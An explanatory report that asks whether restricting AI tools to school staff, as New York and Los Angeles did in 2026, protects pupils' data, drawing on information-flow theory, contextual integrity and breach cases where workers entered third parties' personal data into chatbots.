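# Can limiting AI deployment to staff protect the data of third parties?

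## What a staff-only deployment is and the argument for it

A staff-only deployment is an AI system that an organisation's employees may use but the people it serves may not. Examples include a hospital dictation assistant that only doctors use and a council chatbot that only caseworkers can query. Much of the recent argument over staff-only deployments has come from American schools. On the same day in September 2026, the country's two largest school districts barred most or all of their pupils from using generative AI (software that produces new text, images or audio on request) but still let teachers use it.

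On 2 September, New York City announced that pupils may not use generative AI during the 2026–27 school year in any grade from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, when most are thirteen. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). High-school students are limited to two 45-minute lessons a year about AI, supervised use in career courses, and five pilot programmes open to at most 50,000 of them. Pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English keep the tools they need.

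New York City Public Schools told families in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that teachers and other employees may continue to use AI for lesson planning and operational tasks, provided the tool has passed the Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA), the school system's privacy and security review. They may not use it to grade, to monitor behaviour, or to decide a pupil's placement, promotion or graduation. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, said at the press conference that the guidance to teachers had not changed since March, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026).

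That March guidance is looser than it sounds, because it prohibits staff from entering private student data only into AI tools that the city has not approved. Lizzie Walsh originally wrote that the prohibition covered all AI tools, and had to correct this. New York City Public Schools (2026) recommended AI for scheduling and for first drafts of "non-sensitive" communications. Walsh reported in the Amsterdam News that schools could also use it to find trends in student data, if a trained professional reviewed the results first.

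Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI for all its pupils, an estimated 378,000, on the laptops and tablets the district issues. Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that web-filtering software blocks any site or app in its AI category, even when a pupil signs in to a district profile on a personal device. The block does not apply when a pupil uses a phone and a private account. School board members learned of the decision at a committee meeting. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators had acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June vote to limit screen time.

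Blume added that Los Angeles teachers may still use AI on district devices. *Use of Technology to Support Instruction* (2025), a December memorandum between the district (LAUSD) and its teachers' union (UTLA) that runs to June 2028, treats generative AI as a tool for educators to plan and deliver lessons. Under LAUSD's *Responsible Use Policy (RUP) for District Computer and Network Systems* (2023), however, employees agree to keep personal information about themselves and others out of AI prompts.

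Both cities acted mainly out of concern for learning rather than data protection. Mayor Zohran Mamdani compared AI to a kitchen stove, which a six-year-old should not touch and a sixteen-year-old should learn to use, and Samuels spoke of the struggle through which a first-grader learns to sound out a word. In Los Angeles the chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, told Dale that teaching and learning were at the centre of the decision. Mamdani also promised families that big technology companies would not mine their children's data, and Samuels objected to classroom tools when parents and teachers do not know what information they collect. But a policy like this could help children's reading and reasoning as much as its supporters hope and still do little to protect their records. Data protection is one test of the two policies, though probably not the one either city would most want the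 public to apply.

Technology companies already build products around the same division. Education Week (2026) reported that OpenAI's free workspace for teachers excludes students and that Anthropic limits its classroom product to teachers. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default for school pupils, and administrators can turn it on only for those aged 13 and over. Google's Gemini, by contrast, is open to pupils of all ages. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that a coalition of New York parents, teachers and students had campaigned for a moratorium and was broadly pleased with the policy, but counted the light restrictions on staff among its concerns.

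### What happens to a prompt

In this report, a user is a person who operates an AI system. A third party, or non-user, is someone whose data may be in the system but who neither uses it nor signed the contract for it. The provider is the company that supplies the AI tool or the model behind it. A subprocessor is a company the provider hires that also handles the customer's data, such as the firm that runs the provider's servers.

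Suppose a teacher opens a writing assistant in her browser and asks it to turn some notes into a letter home. Her browser sends what she typed, called the prompt, to the application, which is the part of the product with the text box and the buttons. The application adds standing instructions from the provider, the earlier part of the conversation, any file she has attached, and sometimes passages fetched from a connected mailbox or shared drive. The text it sends on can therefore include a good deal that she never typed and may never have read.

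The application then passes this text to the model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Some providers run their own model, while others rent one from another company, which then receives the teacher's notes and has its own servers and rules. The model reads the text and produces a reply one fragment at a time. Its parameters do not change during this process, so it does not learn a pupil's name when a teacher mentions it. If an assistant seems to remember the pupil a week later, it is normally reading a note that the application saved.

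The systems around the model do keep copies, though. The application usually saves the conversation so that the teacher can return to it. The application's provider may log requests to trace faults, and the company that runs the model may log them to catch abuse, in which case an employee may read some of them. Backups hold further copies. Retention means how long, and for what purposes, a provider stores all this, and each copy can have its own deletion date.

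Training happens later, if at all. The provider might select stored conversations, add them to its training text, and adjust the model's parameters until the model predicts that text better. The contents of the teacher's notes can enter the model itself only at this stage. The provider can train on the notes only if it still has a copy, and whether it is allowed to depends on the contract, the account settings and the law.

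Schools do not always choose when AI tools become available to them. Naveed Hasan, a member of the Education Department's Data Privacy Working Group, told the Amsterdam News that New York's contract for Microsoft 365 did not originally include AI chatbots but now does. Yu (2026), in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?*, reported in November that Google would stop schools from using its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and that Los Angeles was reviewing the announcement. New York said it was disabling AI features in 38 programs already in its classrooms, but officials had not named the programs on the day of the announcement, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

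### A ten-year-old who has never used the system

The rest of the discussion follows a hypothetical ten-year-old pupil who has never used an AI tool at school. In New York, the moratorium covers her. In Los Angeles, the September ban formally changed nothing for her. K-12 Dive reported that only pupils aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools before the ban, and the district's 2023 rules already had younger children promise not to use them.

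A teacher pastes a behaviour note about a pupil into an AI assistant and asks for a gentler version to send to her parents. The note names her and a boy, and describes what she did to him at lunch. Later that week the school counsellor records a meeting with her parents, and an AI notetaker turns the recording into a transcript and a summary. Her parents talk about their separation and a medicine she has started taking. The school office has also connected an assistant to its shared mailbox, so that the secretary can ask questions instead of scrolling. The mailbox holds years of absence notes, allergy forms and messages about who may collect her from school. The assistant can search all of these, even though no one has typed anything about her into it.

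It is hard to tell whether the rules allow all this. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) lists writing messages among the things New York teachers may do with AI. The March guidance recommended this only for non-sensitive messages, and a behaviour note is sensitive. But the city's ban on entering student data applies only to unapproved tools, so a teacher using an approved one could reasonably think she was within the rules. The Los Angeles promise about prompts clearly covers the pasted note, but it fits the notetaker and the mailbox poorly, because nobody there writes a prompt containing the girl's details.

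Some education authorities also expect that staff will use AI to work on children's records. OSSE, the education agency for Washington, DC, has a model policy that lets staff use AI, with safeguards, to draft language for special-education plans and to review and grade pupils' work. Jennifer Watters, who teaches third grade in Queens, told Government Technology that she used AI in grading and lesson planning, and that she assumed personally identifiable information would be off limits.

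### The argument in six premises

Neither city set out the privacy case for a staff-only deployment step by step when it announced its policy. The strongest fair version of that case has six premises, which together support the conclusion that denying children access to AI keeps their data out of AI systems and other people's hands.

1. Most data about children reaches AI through children's own use. A child with a chatbot can write pages in an evening, with no adult deciding what to leave out, and the account adds log-in times and device details. A teacher writes about any one pupil only now and then. If that is right, closing the children's accounts stops the bulk of the flow. It is plausible, but New York could not have checked it: city officials have admitted, Chalkbeat reported, that they have little hard data on how much AI their schools use.

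2. Staff keep identifying details out of the rest. Adults at work have training, a duty of confidence and an employer who can discipline them, none of which applies to a ten-year-old in the same way. Los Angeles has the rule about prompts in writing. The California Department of Education offers districts a model policy under which nobody should enter education records into an AI tool without express authorisation.

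3. The provider soon deletes what still gets in and does not train on it. Schools and other institutions can usually get stricter terms than a person who signs up for a free account. New York's March guidance ruled out training AI models on student information under any circumstances, and California's model policy rules out training public models on it.

4. A model trained on the data would not reveal it. This is a second line of defence, for the case where a provider breaks its word or a setting is wrong. Large models train on trillions of words, and one behaviour note that appears once is a speck among them. Most of what a model takes from such text is general: how teachers phrase things, how letters home begin.

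5. Outsiders cannot reach the data another way. Staff tools sit behind staff log-ins. Taking hundreds of thousands of children off the system removes as many passwords that someone could guess or steal, along with a large group of curious users who might try to talk an assistant into showing them a classmate's file.

6. Law and contract hold the provider to all this. New York State's student privacy law, for example, requires every vendor to sign an agreement about how it will handle student information, and ERMA is where the city confirms that the vendor has done so. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, in *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education’s AI Guidance*, takes a much dimmer view of that review, which it describes as mostly a series of boxes for vendors to check.

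Los Angeles relies more on its employees, who are supposed to keep names out of prompts. New York allows pupils' data into approved tools, so it depends more on its vendors and on the review that approves them. If teachers left out everything that could identify a child, it would hardly matter how long a provider kept its logs. But once a teacher enters the behaviour note under the girl's name, her privacy depends heavily on deletion and account security. The school has to take much of that on trust because it cannot inspect the provider's servers.

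The premise about children's own use is different because it concerns the total amount of data. The moratorium could cut the data that reaches AI companies from a whole district by nine-tenths and still not protect this particular girl. She has never typed anything into an AI system at school, so everything such systems hold about her from school came from adults, who still have their log-ins.

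## Controlling who uses a system and controlling where data goes

New York's moratorium restricts who may log in, but not where a behaviour note goes after a teacher has pasted it. Computer scientists have treated these as separate problems since the 1970s. Access control limits who may operate a system or open a record, as a lock on the school's filing cabinet does. Information-flow control limits where data may travel once someone has it, for example through a rule that the nurse may read an allergy form but may not copy it to the catering company.

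Denning (1976) pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that most access control governs only the act of opening something and ignores the routes that information can take afterwards. In her example, a military computer has to stop a clerk from reading a secret file and from getting its contents through a colleague with the right clearance. A staff-only deployment is a very coarse form of access control, with one list that includes everyone who works for the school and leaves out every child.

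### What happens after someone has permission

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a situation close to that of a teacher using a writing assistant. One program, the customer, runs another, the service, that it may not trust. The customer hands over only the data the job requires, and the computer blocks every unauthorised attempt to read anything else. The service can still do the job badly or pass the input to its owner. The customer can use bad results as evidence for a complaint, but will usually see no sign that its input has leaked.

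A school is in the customer's position. The teacher can tell if the gentler letter is clumsy, but she can't tell whether the provider has kept her note. Lampson was worried about programs that secretly send data out, whereas AI providers mostly describe what they store in their terms of service, which the school has to take on trust.

Lampson called a program that cannot leak its input "confined" and worked out conditions for confinement. The program must keep no memory between calls. If it calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined as well. Most AI assistants fail the memory condition by design because they save conversations. If the assistant's maker rents a model, the condition about other programs covers the company that runs it. Neither condition depends on who the customer is, so removing children from a school's user list does not make either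 one easier to meet.

Denning gave a way to write down which flows of information are allowed. Every piece of information belongs to a class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, for example, medical information may go only to places allowed to hold it, and a document that mixes medical and financial details may go only to places allowed to hold both. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, because information can get from A to C through B. So a school that lets pupil records flow into an assistant, and lets the assistant's text flow into the provider's logs, has let pupil records flow into those logs, whether or not anyone meant to approve that.

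Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned the idea into a test called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands that people give a system, let *G* be the first group, and let *u* be any member of the second. Then *G* does not interfere with the second group if, for every *w* and every *u*,

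*out*(*u*, *w*) = *out*(*u*, *w* without *G*'s commands)

where *out* is what *u* sees at the end.

Suppose *G* is the children of New York and *u* is an employee of the provider who can read its logs. If no child has an account, then *w* contains no commands from children, so deleting them changes nothing and the school passes the test. This guarantee is real, and few other measures could provide it so easily. But the test deletes commands according to who gave them, and a teacher's command can be entirely about a child. The teacher's command containing the girl's note remains after the deletion, so the employee can still read the note.

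Goguen and Meseguer also gave a version that fits the girl better. It deletes every command of a given kind, whoever gave it. If the kind is "commands that put a pupil's details into the assistant", a school protects its pupils only if deleting all of those commands would not change what the provider sees, so one pasted note is enough to fail. A user list, however strict, limits who can give commands but not what the commands contain. If New York cut its list to a single secretary, she could still paste in the whole school's details. She would probably make fewer mistakes than 70 teachers, so a shorter list does lower the risk, but how much depends on her habits.

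### Interdependent privacy

Privacy researchers call the girl's position interdependent privacy, where one person's actions affect the privacy of another. *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin, 2019) traces the term to a 2013 paper by Biczók and Chia about Facebook apps that collected data on the friends of the people who installed them. The survey's simplest example is email. Benjamin Mako Hill ran his own mail server for 15 years to keep his messages from large companies, then worked out that Google had most of them anyway because his friends used Gmail.

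Hill had done everything he could about his own account. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025) explicitly include non-users among the people who may be harmed by someone else's decision to share data. In *Modeling interdependent privacy threats*, Liu and Biczók (2025) add that the affected person usually does not know, has not consented and has no control, and that the person who shares the data usually means no harm. The teacher also means no harm, since she only wants a kinder letter.

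Liu and Biczók also explain why careful reviewers miss such cases. LINDDUN, a standard method engineers use to look for privacy threats in a design, concentrates on threats to the system's direct users. When someone uploads an address book, only the uploader has consented, and an analyst who follows the method may overlook the people listed in it. A school official who asks an AI provider what it collects from its users could likewise get a complete and truthful answer that doesn't mention the girl.

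Hill could not tell his friends which mail service to use, but a school can give its teachers rules and discipline those who ignore them. This difference favours the staff-only policy. Whether teachers follow such rules is an empirical question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* that people using ChatGPT commonly disclosed other people's details when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients.

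### Contextual integrity and the behaviour note

Some sharing of data about a child is still appropriate. The nurse has to know about an allergy, and the parents have to hear what happened at lunch. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, around this point. On her account, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the legitimate norms of the setting, such as a school, a clinic or a friendship.

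A norm of this kind has five parameters, according to Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, for instance "in confidence", "with a parent's consent" or "because the law requires it". Nissenbaum insists on giving a value to all five, because a description that leaves one out is ambiguous. For the behaviour note, they come out like this:

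| Parameter | The teacher sends a letter to the girl's parents | The teacher pastes her note into the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The teacher | The teacher |
| Recipient | The girl's parents | The provider, and any company that runs the model or the servers |
| Subject | The girl (a careful teacher leaves the boy's name out) | The girl and the boy |
| Type of information | Her behaviour at lunch, in softened words | Her behaviour at lunch, in the teacher's first, blunter words |
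| Transmission principle | In confidence, because parents should know | On the provider's terms, probably without either family knowing |

A staff-only rule controls only the sender, which is the same in both columns. The city's review of AI tools controls the recipient and the transmission principle, because the city chooses the providers and makes them sign agreements. The Los Angeles rule against personal information in prompts controls the subject and the type of information. These measures can do a good deal to protect the girl, but a city could adopt any of them without banning pupils from using the tools.

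In Nissenbaum's theory, a flow of information that breaks an established norm can still be justified. She starts with a presumption in favour of the norm, then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Her main example of those purposes comes from medicine, where patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away. Parents who learn that an AI company holds a recording of their meeting might likewise stop telling the counsellor about their separation, and then the school can do less for their daughter. In favour of the new flow, a better letter may keep the parents on good terms with the teacher.

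Someone defending the teacher could object that the table shouldn't count the company behind a writing assistant as a recipient, since nobody counts a photocopier's manufacturer as one when a teacher copies a note. Whether the two cases are alike depends on Lampson's conditions. If the assistant keeps nothing of the note once the letter is done, and sends it to nothing that keeps it, the cases are alike and the girl has lost very little. If a copy stays on the provider's servers, the provider has received the note in the ordinary sense. Nissenbaum has also come to think that the theory may need a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the data, partly because one company can acquire another's data by buying the company.

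### The case for limiting users

So far, only other people have written about the girl. If the school gave her an account, she would probably become the largest source of data about herself. Preventing this is the main benefit of banning pupils from using the system.

Nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 children and teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. The figure is 36% for nine-year-olds, 55% for eleven-year-olds and 73% for thirteen-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Those who had used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour on it. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports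 that most children say they use chatbots for homework help and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

Teenagers often type private things into chatbots. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they might to a friend. Of the 758 who had used one, 24% had shared personal or private information, such as a real name, a location or a secret. That is about one in six of all the teenagers surveyed. Among users, 33% had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a real person. The 24% is probably too low, because it is hard to discuss a serious matter without revealing anything personal, and some teenagers may not have thought of talking about their worries as "sharing information". Robb and Mann note that Character.AI's terms of June 2025 gave the company a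 perpetual and irrevocable licence to use what its users wrote.

These figures cover consumer products that children mostly use in their own time, and Robb and Mann told their respondents to leave out homework helpers. Pupils would share less personal information with a classroom tool under a school contract, and the contract should provide better terms. The surveys are therefore good evidence of what children are willing to tell a chatbot, but weaker evidence of what a school ban prevents. A pupil who loses access to the school's tool can still open a private account on her phone, which the school's contract would not cover. It is unknown how many children will do that because of the bans.

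A child with an account also gives the system information that no teacher would write down. If she speaks to the tool, it receives her voice. It can log when she works, how long she hesitates and which answers she gets wrong, and link all of this to one account for years. Nissenbaum admits that her theory has difficulty with such raw data. A single mouse click means nothing, so no norm has grown up around it, yet companies can combine clicks to infer things that people would consider very private, such as that a child cannot read well. Keeping the child off the system deals with this better than any rule about appropriate flows could, because the data is never created.

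The policy then leaves data entry to adults, who have duties as staff. A teacher can consider whether the assistant needs the boy's name, which a ten-year-old is unlikely to do. Chatbots can also make it hard to hold back information. Zhang and colleagues saw users reveal more and more as ChatGPT asked for details.

There is also a practical argument for limiting who uses a system, and it may be the best one. Schools can enforce a user list, as Los Angeles does with web-filtering software. Flow control is far harder, as its inventors admitted, and a school that waited for proper flow control before protecting anyone would wait a long time. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Denning's main difficulty was that information can move without anyone copying it. For example, if a school's standard letter mentions a support meeting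 only when a pupil has been in trouble, a letter that doesn't mention it reveals that the pupil hasn't been. Her method also needs a class for every piece of data, and nobody has marked each sentence in the school's mailbox as medical, family or routine.

### The same sentence, a harmless tool and a connected mailbox

The two kinds of control can lead to different results in cases schools could easily face. Suppose the girl types into a classroom chatbot: "My parents are separating and I have started taking medicine." Her teacher types into a staff assistant: "Her parents are separating and she has started taking medicine." A staff-only policy blocks the girl's sentence and allows the teacher's. If one provider supplies both tools on the same terms, both sentences would reach the same servers. Under Denning's scheme they belong to the same class, because the class depends on what the sentence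 contains.

The girl will probably write more than her teacher, but she knows what she wrote and could choose to stop. She doesn't know that her teacher wrote anything. The teacher's version may also include her full name and date of birth, and a reader would be more inclined to believe it.

Suppose a spelling game for seven-year-olds runs a small AI model on the classroom tablet itself. It has no accounts, the children tap letters instead of typing, and it erases everything when they close it. The game meets both of Lampson's conditions. It also passes the noninterference test with all the children using it, since the provider sees the same thing whether the class played or not. The exception is billing, which Lampson lists as a possible leak. If the school pays per game, the provider learns how many games the class played. A ban that covers the game does nothing for privacy. Adding a text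 box would undo the guarantee, because children could type anything into it, and a notice asking them to leave out their names would not confine the program.

Only staff can open the school office's assistant, which is connected to the shared mailbox, so it meets any restriction on who may use it. Judged by where data goes, it is the worst of these tools. If the secretary asks why the girl was away in March, the answer might draw on an absence note, a medical form and a message about which parent may collect her. Under Denning's rule, that answer may go only to someone who may see all three kinds of record. A secretary may well need attendance records but not the others. If the assistant can search the whole mailbox for anyone who asks, the school has in practice put every record into one class. Such connections can also leak data to outsiders, but even without a leak, restricting the secretary's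 assistant to attendance records would probably protect this girl more than the ban on pupil accounts does.

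## How data about non-users gets into staff-only systems

Staff can put data about a pupil into an AI system she never uses by typing or pasting it, uploading a file that contains it, connecting the system to records that hold it, or recording a conversation about her. The model may also have already learned about her from a web page. The second premise of the argument for staff-only tools was that staff keep identifying details out, which depends on somebody reading the data before it goes in. A teacher reads every word she types, but few people read a whole spreadsheet before uploading it, and hardly anyone reads through a mailbox before connecting an assistant to it.

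### Typing and pasting

The best-documented case comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT in 2023 to help write a report for the Children's Court, which was deciding whether to protect a young child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, concluded in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) that the worker had entered names and details of the risk assessment. The report mentioned a doll that the father had used for sexual purposes, and later counted it among the family's strengths as one of the child's "age-appropriate toys". The worker's manager approved the report. A department lawyer noticed the strange wording about a week later, and the department withdrew the report. The mistake did not change what happened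 to the child, but information about the child, both parents and a carer had gone to OpenAI.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering anything personal, and said they removed names first. Nobody could check this, because an employer's logs show that someone opened the ChatGPT website but not what they typed or what came back. OVIC had to decide what was more likely. Colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them the tool, and the passages that looked like ChatGPT's work were full of names. The worker had also used ChatGPT to save time, and taking out every name and putting it back would have used up much of the time saved. The same is true for anyone who pastes a note into a chatbot because they are busy.

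The case suggests that a general duty of confidence is not enough. The worker broke several parts of the department's policy on acceptable use of technology, and the department also had online courses on privacy and security. But it had no rules about generative AI and had not trained staff in its risks, so the case is weaker evidence of how well a specific rule works, such as Los Angeles's ban on personal information in prompts.

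It is also unclear how widespread the practice was. The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use, such as American spelling and oddly glowing descriptions of families. These are suspected cases, because reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from bad practice. OVIC examined nine of them and thought staff had probably entered personal information into ChatGPT in those too.

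Some schools have given staff more precise instructions. Chalkbeat's *AI tools and student data* describes how Moore Public Schools, near Oklahoma City, trained principals to draft behaviour reports with ChatGPT soon after its release. The principals could describe what a pupil had done but had to leave out the pupil's name, and they then moved the result into the district's own template. Individuals sometimes remove names without being told to. One user in the ChatGPT conversations that Zhang and colleagues examined had replaced every name in a set of patients' messages with a placeholder, though this may not be enough to hide the patients' identities.

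### Uploading files

Protecting other people's data is much harder when staff upload a whole spreadsheet. After floods in northern New South Wales in 2022, the state offered to buy back, rebuild or raise damaged homes. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the agency in charge, the NSW Reconstruction Authority, uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. Forensic analysts confirmed that it contained data on 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information. The authority found no evidence that any of the data had become public. The public learned of the upload more than six months after it happened, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of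 flood victims' data to ChatGPT*.

This case also weakens the first premise, that most data about children reaches AI through their own use. That premise rested partly on the claim that a teacher writes about any one pupil only now and then, but a person can upload a spreadsheet without writing about anyone in it. A spreadsheet of that size has at least 120,000 cells, or about 59 for each person affected, though some were probably empty or harmless. Schools have similar files, such as a year group's attendance, allergies and reading scores, and a teacher who wants to know which children are falling behind could upload one in a few seconds.

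People often seem to enter too much data because they want it analysed. Zhang and colleagues found that users were especially likely to disclose sensitive information in conversations about data analysis, because many copied in a whole table.

The Dutch city of Eindhoven found that its staff had uploaded many files with personal data about residents and employees to public AI websites, and it reported a breach to the Dutch data protection authority on 23 October 2025, according to Lintermans, in *Privacy and LLMs*. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience rather than malice, and notes that their scope and consequences are unclear. The authority has had similar reports from private companies. Computable describes one from a telecoms firm, where an employee had entered a file of customers' addresses into a chatbot.

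The cases in Victoria, New South Wales and Eindhoven all involved public chatbots. They are good evidence of what staff will enter, but weaker evidence of what happens to data in a tool that a school has reviewed and contracted for. Lintermans reports that Eindhoven responded by blocking ChatGPT, asking OpenAI to delete the files and allowing only Microsoft's Copilot. That probably gives residents better terms, but it does not keep their files out of AI systems. A caseworker who used to upload a resident's file to ChatGPT against the rules might now upload it to Copilot with the city's permission.

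### Connected records

When staff connect an assistant to a mailbox or a database, the software selects what to read. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort the data that flows through AI systems into three types: what users enter, what the system retrieves from documents and other programs, and public text. They point out that ChatGPT and Claude both offer connectors that automatically bring in a user's outside data, and that the copies often end up scattered, so the user has to delete them by hand.

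A school secretary may never see most of what her AI assistant retrieves. If she asks who is absent today, it might retrieve a mother's message about her daughter's hospital appointment and use only the girl's name and the date. The secretary sees one name and no medical information, although the model has processed the whole message.

Staff can also build such connections themselves. In February 2026, a professor in Eindhoven drew criticism for sending student data to OpenAI through a tool he had developed (NL Times, *Eindhoven professor under fire for sending student data to OpenAI*, 2026). Anyone who can write a little code, or ask an AI model to write it, can link a class register to a model in an afternoon, and the pupils would have no reason to suspect it.

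### Recorded meetings

A staff-only rule does not keep non-users' speech out of AI notetakers. In the school counsellor's meeting, only the counsellor has an account, but the girl's parents do much of the talking. They speak into a system they are not allowed to use, as a patient does when a doctor's dictation assistant is running.

The counsellor also loses the chance to decide what to leave out. In handwritten notes, she might write "some changes at home" and skip the details of the separation. The notetaker records those details, along with whatever the parents say about the boy from lunch, whose parents aren't in the room. She can ask for permission first, but the girl's parents can't consent for the boy's family. She can also pause the recording when the talk turns to medicine, though people rarely give warning before they say something private.

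A summary can also create new data about the girl. If the notetaker confuses her medicine with her brother's, the error could go into her file unless the counsellor spots it. Both the author and a manager missed a much more obvious mistake in the Victorian court report.

### Public text that a model has already learned from

Companies train large models on huge collections of web pages, and a ten-year-old may well appear in some of them, such as a swimming result, a school newsletter, or a local news story about a bake sale. Nobody checks these pages one by one. Mireshghallah and Li mention that a December 2024 archive of the web, which several AI companies have used for training, contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. If working passwords get through, a child's name in a newsletter will too. They also show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of someone's pet in a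 hidden comment on a web page, so a model that can search the web can find details it didn't learn in training.

A school's AI policy doesn't affect this. The swimming result would be there whether every child in New York had an account or no teacher did. The school can influence only what it publishes, so leaving surnames out of the newsletter would help more than any rule about log-ins.

### Which routes researchers study

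Mireshghallah and Li also looked at how much attention researchers have given to different kinds of leaks. They collected 1,322 papers on privacy and AI from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and sorted them by the type of incident each could help detect or prevent. They listed the usual victim of each type. The examples in the last column apply their categories to the girl.

| Type of incident | Share of papers | Victim listed | How it could affect the girl |
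|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats text it learned in training | 48.4% | The user, or a bystander with public data | A model trained on teachers' conversations repeats the behaviour note |
| Stored conversations get out through the provider | 43.6% | The user | Hackers steal the provider's logs, with the note in them |
| A model infers private facts from ordinary text or images | 5.8% | A bystander | Someone uses a model to work out where the child in an unnamed note lives |
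| An assistant leaks conversations or connected records | 2.0% | The user | The office assistant puts her allergy form into an email to another family |
| A search tool collects scattered public facts | 0.2% | A bystander with public data | A stranger asks a tool for everything online about her |

The connected mailbox falls in a category with only about 26 papers in ten years, partly because assistants with access to people's mailboxes are new. A count going back to 2016 therefore understates researchers' current interest in them. The three neglected categories account for 20% of papers by language-processing specialists and 13.4% of those by security specialists, compared with 4.4% of papers at machine-learning conferences. An AI model sorted the papers, and its labels matched human labels on 96% of a sample of 50.

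The 43.6% for stored conversations is less reassuring than it looks, because much of that work develops ways to avoid collecting data centrally, such as running the model on the user's own device or computing on encrypted text. Most commercial assistants don't do this. Mireshghallah and Li think this research does little about people who agree to terms they haven't understood, or about courts that order a company to keep its records.

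For stored conversations and connected records, the table lists only the user as a victim, a gap that matters more for schools. When a teacher pastes in a behaviour note, the teacher is the user and might be embarrassed if it leaked, but the girl and the boy are the ones whose classmates would read about them. Elsewhere, Mireshghallah and Li do recognise the problem, noting that when an app passes its customers' text to another company's model, the people the data is about usually cannot know about this or control it.

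### How often people enter other people's details

There seems to be no published count of how often staff enter details about the people they serve. Four studies come close, but each lacks something such a count would need.

Zhang and colleagues examined whose personal data appeared in 50,496 ChatGPT conversations that users of a browser extension had shared between December 2022 and March 2023. Software picked out conversations that appeared to contain personal details, and the researchers read 200 of them, labelling each detail as about the user, about others or about both. They found real personal information in 106. They had deliberately oversampled conversations with many personal details, so this 53% rate can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users. Some of the users who disclosed other people's details were clearly at work. For example, a lawyer pasted in information about a client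 to get help with an opening statement. But the researchers say only that disclosing other people's details was common, without giving a figure, and they did not sample staff specifically.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), another early study, reported a much higher figure. It analysed 5,000 conversations from people who had received free access to ChatGPT's models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Detection software found personal information in more than 70% of them, even though the publishers had already tried to remove it. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that such software does not look for, such as drug use or sexual preferences. However, most of the detected items were names of people and organisations, and many of the people were characters in stories that users had asked for. The 70% also includes conversations where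 the personal details were about the users themselves.

The largest study, *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), is more recent and found a far lower rate. It examined 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that people had made public through a sharing link, and found a privacy risk in 8,131, or 8.1%. Unlike the 70%, this rate excludes public figures and well-known places. It is also probably too low, as Mollaeefar and colleagues point out, because people are less likely to share a conversation that they consider private. Three experts checked 200 of the results by hand and found that the AI model that sorted the conversations had missed 31% of those with a privacy risk. The study found 1,492 disclosures of names but counted users' own names together with other people's, so it gives no rate for third parties either.

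Mollaeefar and colleagues found that in long conversations with a chatbot, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the chat. They suggest that people may grow comfortable with the chatbot, but accept that the task could explain the pattern, since someone may ask for general advice first and give the particulars later. A teacher who starts with a general question about lunchtime behaviour could easily end up describing one child.

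Only one of the four samples consists of staff. In *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues studied more than 150,000 prompts that over 4,400 teachers wrote in October 2024 on SchoolAI, a platform for schools. About two in five prompts concerned the curriculum, which teachers can discuss without mentioning a child. Only 6.2% were requests for things like emails to parents. This is some evidence that teachers seldom write about individual pupils. But SchoolAI removed identifying details before sharing the records, so the researchers could not see how many pupils' names the teachers had typed.

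The examples still show teachers mentioning pupils. One teacher told the assistant that a girl had no behaviour problems and was an example to her classmates. Teachers also changed subjects within a conversation, moving from lesson planning to a struggling reader to a message for families, so details from separate requests can end up together.

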